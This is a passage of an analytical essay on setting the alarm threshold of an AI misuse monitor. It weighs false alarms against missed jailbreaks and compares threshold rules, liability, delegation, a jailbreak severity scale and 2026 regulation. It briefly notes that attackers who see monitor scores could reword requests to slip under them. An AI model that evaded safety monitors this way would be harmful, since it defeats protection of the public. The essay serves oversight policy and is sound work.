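|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 100 | 2.27 | 11,700 | 768 |
| The developer | 1,000 | 1.50 | 66,700 | 933 |

Counting the developer's loss of business adds 55,000 false alarms a day, and its users bear most of them. Some protection for the developer may still be fair, since few companies would pay to build a model that anyone could copy cheaply. Users may also benefit in the long run if it pays for better models.

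Anthropic's safety argument applies most strongly to copiers who would release a model without safeguards, and less strongly to a careful competitor. An outsider can't easily tell which of these considerations determined the threshold. Anthropic could help by publishing separate figures for this classifier, because the trigger rate it gave at launch covers copying, cybersecurity and biology together.

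## Agreeing on a setting

Suppose the developer in the running example considers a miss as bad as 10,000 false alarms, while the government considers it as bad as 1,000,000. The monitor can block at only one threshold, and the table compares four ways to choose it. The last two columns give each party's expected loss as a multiple of the lowest that party could achieve with the same monitor.

| Who or what determines the threshold | Threshold | False alarms a day | Misses a day | Developer's cost | Government's cost |
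|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 2.27 | 11,700 | 2.3 | 1 | 6.7 |
| The government | 0.73 | 232,000 | 0.12 | 6.7 | 1 |
| Geometric mean of the cost ratios (100,000) | 1.50 | 66,800 | 0.67 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Arithmetic mean of the cost ratios (505,000) | 0.96 | 168,500 | 0.21 | 4.9 | 1.1 |

### Letting one party decide

In practice the developer usually sets the threshold. It knows the detector best and can change the setting within hours, and everyone knows whom to hold responsible. But it has little reason to count harm that falls on others. A US policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), criticizes letting companies decide for themselves how much protection is enough.

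Outsiders who find a weakness have little influence over how developers respond. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he reports that developers listen to such findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes, and don't guarantee to act.

If the government decides instead, the developer and its users bear the extra burden. Officials also know less about the detector than the developer does, and their powers can be crude. The June 2026 order cut off everyone's access to Fable 5, although a lower threshold might have addressed the same concern.

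### Meeting in the middle

The best threshold depends on the logarithm of the cost ratio, so the geometric mean of the two parties' ratios gives a threshold exactly halfway between their own. At this threshold, 1.50, the developer's expected cost is 73,500 a day (66,800 from false alarms and 6,700 from misses), compared with 34,900 at its own threshold. The government's is 735,000, compared with 349,000. Each party's cost is 2.1 times its minimum, and any other threshold would raise that multiple for one of them.

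Both could also accept this compromise, although each would reject the other's preferred threshold. Any threshold between 1.31 and 1.69 is better for the developer than no monitor and better for the government than blocking everything, so they can bargain over where in that range to set it.

What happens if they fail to agree determines whether they bargain at all and where in that range they settle. If the developer keeps its own threshold, it has no reason to accept a setting that doubles its cost. It has a good reason to make concessions if the government can suspend the model.

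The two multiples are equal because of the example's base rate. With 100 harmful sessions a day instead of 10, the geometric mean would leave the developer at 1.8 times its minimum and the government at 2.2 times.

The two parties could instead minimize the sum of their losses, which amounts to using the arithmetic mean of their ratios. The larger ratio then dominates, so the government gets nearly what it wants, while the developer would be better off with no monitor.

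A compromise also treats both ratios as equally legitimate. If the developer's ratio is low only because the developer ignores harm to outsiders, the average will also undercount that harm. The parties should first make sure they are counting the same harms and using the same facts, and average their ratios only if they still disagree.

### Limiting both error rates

Parties that can't agree on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm may still agree on a maximum rate for each. Suppose they allow the monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless sessions and miss at most 10% of harmful ones. In the running example, any threshold between 1.28 and 1.72 satisfies both limits. This range is almost the same as the one for bargaining.

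Stricter limits may be impossible to meet. If the limits on the miss rate and the false alarm rate were both 1%, no threshold would work for a monitor with a d′ of 3, because it would need a d′ of about 4.7. This can be an advantage, because a pair of limits sets a minimum quality for the detector that a developer can't meet by trading one error for the other.

The limit on misses is harder to check, because a tester can measure the miss rate only on known attacks. The parties also need to review the limits when the base rate changes, as they would with a cap on a single error.

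Some public tests already cover both errors. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, including when testers use common tricks to get around refusals. The index is useful to someone choosing a model, but a regulator would need the two error rates separately, because any index that combines them already gives each error a relative weight.

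### Making the developer pay for both errors

A government can change what each error costs the developer, rather than choose the threshold itself. Suppose a wrongful block does $1 of harm and a miss does $100,000, so society should weigh a miss 100,000 times as heavily as a wrongful block. The developer loses 20 cents when it wrongly blocks a user and $2,000 when it misses an attack, so it weighs a miss only 10,000 times as heavily.

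If courts make it pay the full $100,000 for each miss but nothing more for false alarms, its ratio rises to 500,000 and it flags about 168,000 harmless sessions a day. It now blocks too much instead of too little. If it also has to pay the remaining 80 cents for each wrongful block, its ratio becomes 100,000 and it chooses a threshold of 1.50 on its own. The payments for wrongful blocks would total about $20 million a year.

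This is the same lesson as in Takáts's model of banks, where fines for misses alone led to useless reports. The attraction is that the developer uses its own knowledge of the detector, and it gains from improving it. But several things can go wrong:

- Victims can't trace most misses. If they trace only one in ten, the developer has to pay ten times the harm in each of those cases to have the right incentive.
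- A company can't pay more than it owns. Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that people who can't pay for all the harm they might do take too little care, and a catastrophe could exceed the value of any developer. Compulsory insurance helps only up to the insured amount.
- Compensation attracts people who trigger the monitor on purpose. The developer could instead pay into a fund, or refund only users who win an appeal.

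Someone also has to put a price on each error, so the parties' disagreement moves from the threshold to the size of the payments.

### Sharing the scores

The parties can also share one detector and each apply their own threshold to its scores. This works well when each party controls a separate action. For example, a company can set one threshold for stopping its software agent while the developer uses another for logging. Verified access similarly allows different thresholds for different users.

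Sharing scores doesn't work when the parties want different things for the same session. The threshold in effect is the government's 0.73 if either the developer or the government can block a session alone, and the developer's 2.27 if both have to agree to block it. The parties are then still choosing a threshold, but less visibly, through the rule for combining their votes.

Sharing also has drawbacks. A government that reviewed everything above 0.73 would receive 232,000 harmless conversations a day. An attacker who could see the scores could also reword a request until its score fell, so the developer should share scores only with people it trusts.

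### Paying for a better detector

With a d′ of 4 instead of 3, the halfway threshold is 2.0, and the monitor raises 22,750 false alarms and misses 0.23 harmful sessions a day. The developer's expected loss is 25,000 and the government's is 250,000. Both are lower than the 34,900 and 349,000 that each could achieve with the old detector by choosing the threshold itself. A d′ of about 3.7 would be enough to match those old figures.

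Parties that are far apart should therefore consider working on the detector before they argue at length about the threshold. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams, but it still launched with a very wide safety margin. A better detector takes time to build, attackers adapt to it, and someone still has to choose a threshold in the meantime.

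### Why parties may not tell the truth

Most of these methods use figures that the parties supply, so a party may gain by distorting them. If the government in the example claims a ratio of 100 million, the geometric mean rises to 1 million and the government gets the threshold it wants. If the developer instead claims a ratio of 100, the mean falls to 10,000 and the developer gets the threshold it wants. If both exaggerate in this way, the threshold is 1.50 again, but a party that stayed honest while the other exaggerated would have got the other's preferred threshold.

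One remedy is to use the median of the proposed thresholds instead of the average. Suppose an independent panel proposes a third threshold, and everyone accepts the middle one. If the developer's proposal is already the highest, raising it further doesn't change the result. The developer could change the result only by proposing a threshold below the middle one, which would move the result further from what it wants. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that such rules give nobody a reason to lie, as long as each party likes a setting less the further it is from that party's favorite in either direction. However, whoever appoints the panel has a good deal of power.

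#### Distorted evidence

A party can also misreport facts. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied this in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, someone with private information sends a message to someone else, who makes a decision that affects both. The two people want somewhat different decisions, and there is no penalty for lying.

Suppose the government sets the threshold but only the developer knows the base rate of harm. If the government believed the developer, the developer would understate the base rate just enough to raise the threshold to the level it prefers. The government expects this and discounts the claim. Crawford and Sobel show that the developer's message can be truthful only if it is vague, such as "harm is rare" rather than a number, and that it becomes vaguer as the parties' aims diverge.

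In their simplest example, the message conveys nothing once the gap between the parties' preferred decisions is at least a quarter of the range in which the best decision could lie. Suppose the base rate could be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 10 million, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The government's best threshold is then somewhere between −0.80 and 2.27, a range of 3.07. The developer always wants a threshold 1.53 higher than the government does, which is half of that range, so its message conveys nothing. The same is true if the two parties' cost ratios differ by a factor of ten. If they differ by a factor of two, the developer can credibly send up to three different messages.

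The calculation assumes that each party's loss grows with the square of the distance between the chosen threshold and the one it prefers, which is only roughly true here. It also leaves out reputation and penalties for lying, both of which make honesty more attractive.

#### Delegating within limits

If the government can't rely on what the developer says, it may do better to let the developer decide. Economists who study delegation, following early work by Bengt Holmström, look for limits that let the agent use its knowledge without giving it complete freedom.

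Suppose the developer's ratio is 100,000, a tenth of the government's, and the government is as unsure about the base rate as before. Under the same assumptions, compared with the best fixed threshold, giving the developer a free choice reduces the government's expected loss by a quarter, and letting it choose any threshold up to 1.50 reduces the loss by half. With this cap, the developer still lowers the threshold when it knows harm is common but can't raise it far when harm is rare.

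Delegation is useful only when the parties' aims are fairly close. With the original hundredfold difference, the government gains nothing by delegating and does best to fix the threshold at 0.73.

Direct testing is better than relying on a developer's claims or on trust. After the suspension, Anthropic promised the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a release. A government that measures the miss rate itself doesn't have to interpret the developer's claims about it, though it still depends on the developer for information about live traffic.

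### A common scale for bypasses

When the government acted against Fable 5, it and Anthropic had no shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
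- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it.

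Anthropic illustrates the capability criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have been serious because no other tool could find it, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner can.

The scale would have made the June dispute more precise. Anthropic's account implied a capability gain of about zero, and the officials' a high one. Both sides could have run the same tests on the same models and compared results.

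It would not have settled what to do, because the draft doesn't say at which level a government should restrict a model, or who assigns the level when the developer and the government disagree. Gleave's experience suggests that developers will dispute the scores. Because a level can go up but not down, the scale is also biased toward avoiding misses rather than false alarms.

More importantly for setting a threshold, none of the four criteria covers the harmless requests that a fix would block. The scale therefore helps estimate only how bad a miss is, which is half of the cost ratio. If each level were five times as serious as the one below it, moving up one level would justify lowering the threshold in the running example by about 0.54, assuming the cost of a false alarm and the number of attacks stayed the same.

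Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the draft follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. Those teams have learned that severity scores alone are a poor guide to what to fix first, because attackers never use most flaws. Ferreira's (2026) *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that by November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed its own CVSS-style system.

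### What laws and codes require

The main AI rules of 2026 don't limit how many misses or false alarms a misuse monitor may have. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign it define their own levels of acceptable risk and allow a safety margin for uncertainty, but the code sets no maximum error rate. For "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act separately requires providers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. That requirement would not normally apply to a chatbot's misuse classifier.

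California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Lying therefore carries a penalty, unlike in Crawford and Sobel's model, but a developer can still say little about its error rates. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

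The published frameworks set thresholds for when a model needs safeguards, not for the score at which a monitor raises an alarm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies and describes these capability thresholds, such as a model's potential to help someone develop biological weapons. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

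Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a developer to report how many harmless users its monitor blocks. The legal pressure on developers is almost entirely to reduce misses, so customers have to press them to reduce false alarms.

Newer initiatives could add error rates, but it isn't clear that they will. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. The White House isn't releasing the framework publicly, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), so outsiders can't see whether it covers safeguards' errors. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute doesn't seek to impose requirements but hopes to develop practices that could later inform formal standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic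 are planning a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It could agree on test methods quickly, but blocked users and potential victims would have no obvious voice in it.

Under the US policy proposal, which goes furthest, government agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as they do for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would check compliance. Limits on the rates of misses and false alarms would fit well into such a system.

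### A record that a reviewer can check

Even without a legal standard, a developer can write down how it chose a threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning. A much shorter document is enough for a monitor's threshold. Here is a possible record of the compromise in the running example, with invented test results.

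| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What counts as harmful | Writing working exploits counts as harmful; debugging and analyzing malware for defense do not |
| Costs assumed | One miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms (developer) or 1,000,000 (government); compromise 100,000 |
| Base rate | 10 harmful sessions per million, plausibly 3 to 30 |
| Detector and threshold | Version number, threshold 1.50 |
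| False alarm rate | 6.7%, from one day's traffic; sampling error below 0.1 percentage points |
| Miss rate | 6.7% (40 of 600 test attacks), plausibly 5% to 9%; unknown for new kinds of attack |
| Response | Block the request, tell the user and offer an appeal |
| Decision | Names of those who approved it, and any objections |
| Next review | In six months, or earlier if a trigger occurs |

The parties should define harm first because both error rates depend on the definition. Anthropic's detailed published list for Fable 5 classes exploit development as high-risk and debugging as benign. The parties should record harmless requests within a deliberate safety margin separately from unintended errors, so that readers can see how many harmless users the monitor affects in total.

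The ranges matter as much as the estimates, since AISI warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. The parties also need a fixed review date, even if nothing seems to have changed, because Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In its template safety framework, METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, calls for a reassessment at least once a year and after any material change. For a monitor that faces active attackers, every six months seems more sensible.

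The developer should decide on the triggers in advance, before anyone has an interest in ignoring them. For this monitor, they could be:

- The estimated base rate triples or falls to a third. Keeping the old threshold would then cost about 21% more than the best one, at the compromise ratio.
- At least 13 of 100 known attacks get through in a weekly test. If the miss rate is still 6.7%, this will happen by chance less than once a year.
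- The developer changes the detector, the rules for what counts as harmful, or the response to an alarm, including the fallback model.
- Someone reports a jailbreak rated CJS-3 or higher.
- Another widely available model gains the same dangerous ability, so that a miss does less additional harm.

A reviewer can then put the recorded figures into the threshold rule. Here they give a required likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 1.50. If the recorded figures don't lead to the recorded threshold, the developer chose that threshold for some other reason and should add the reason to the record.
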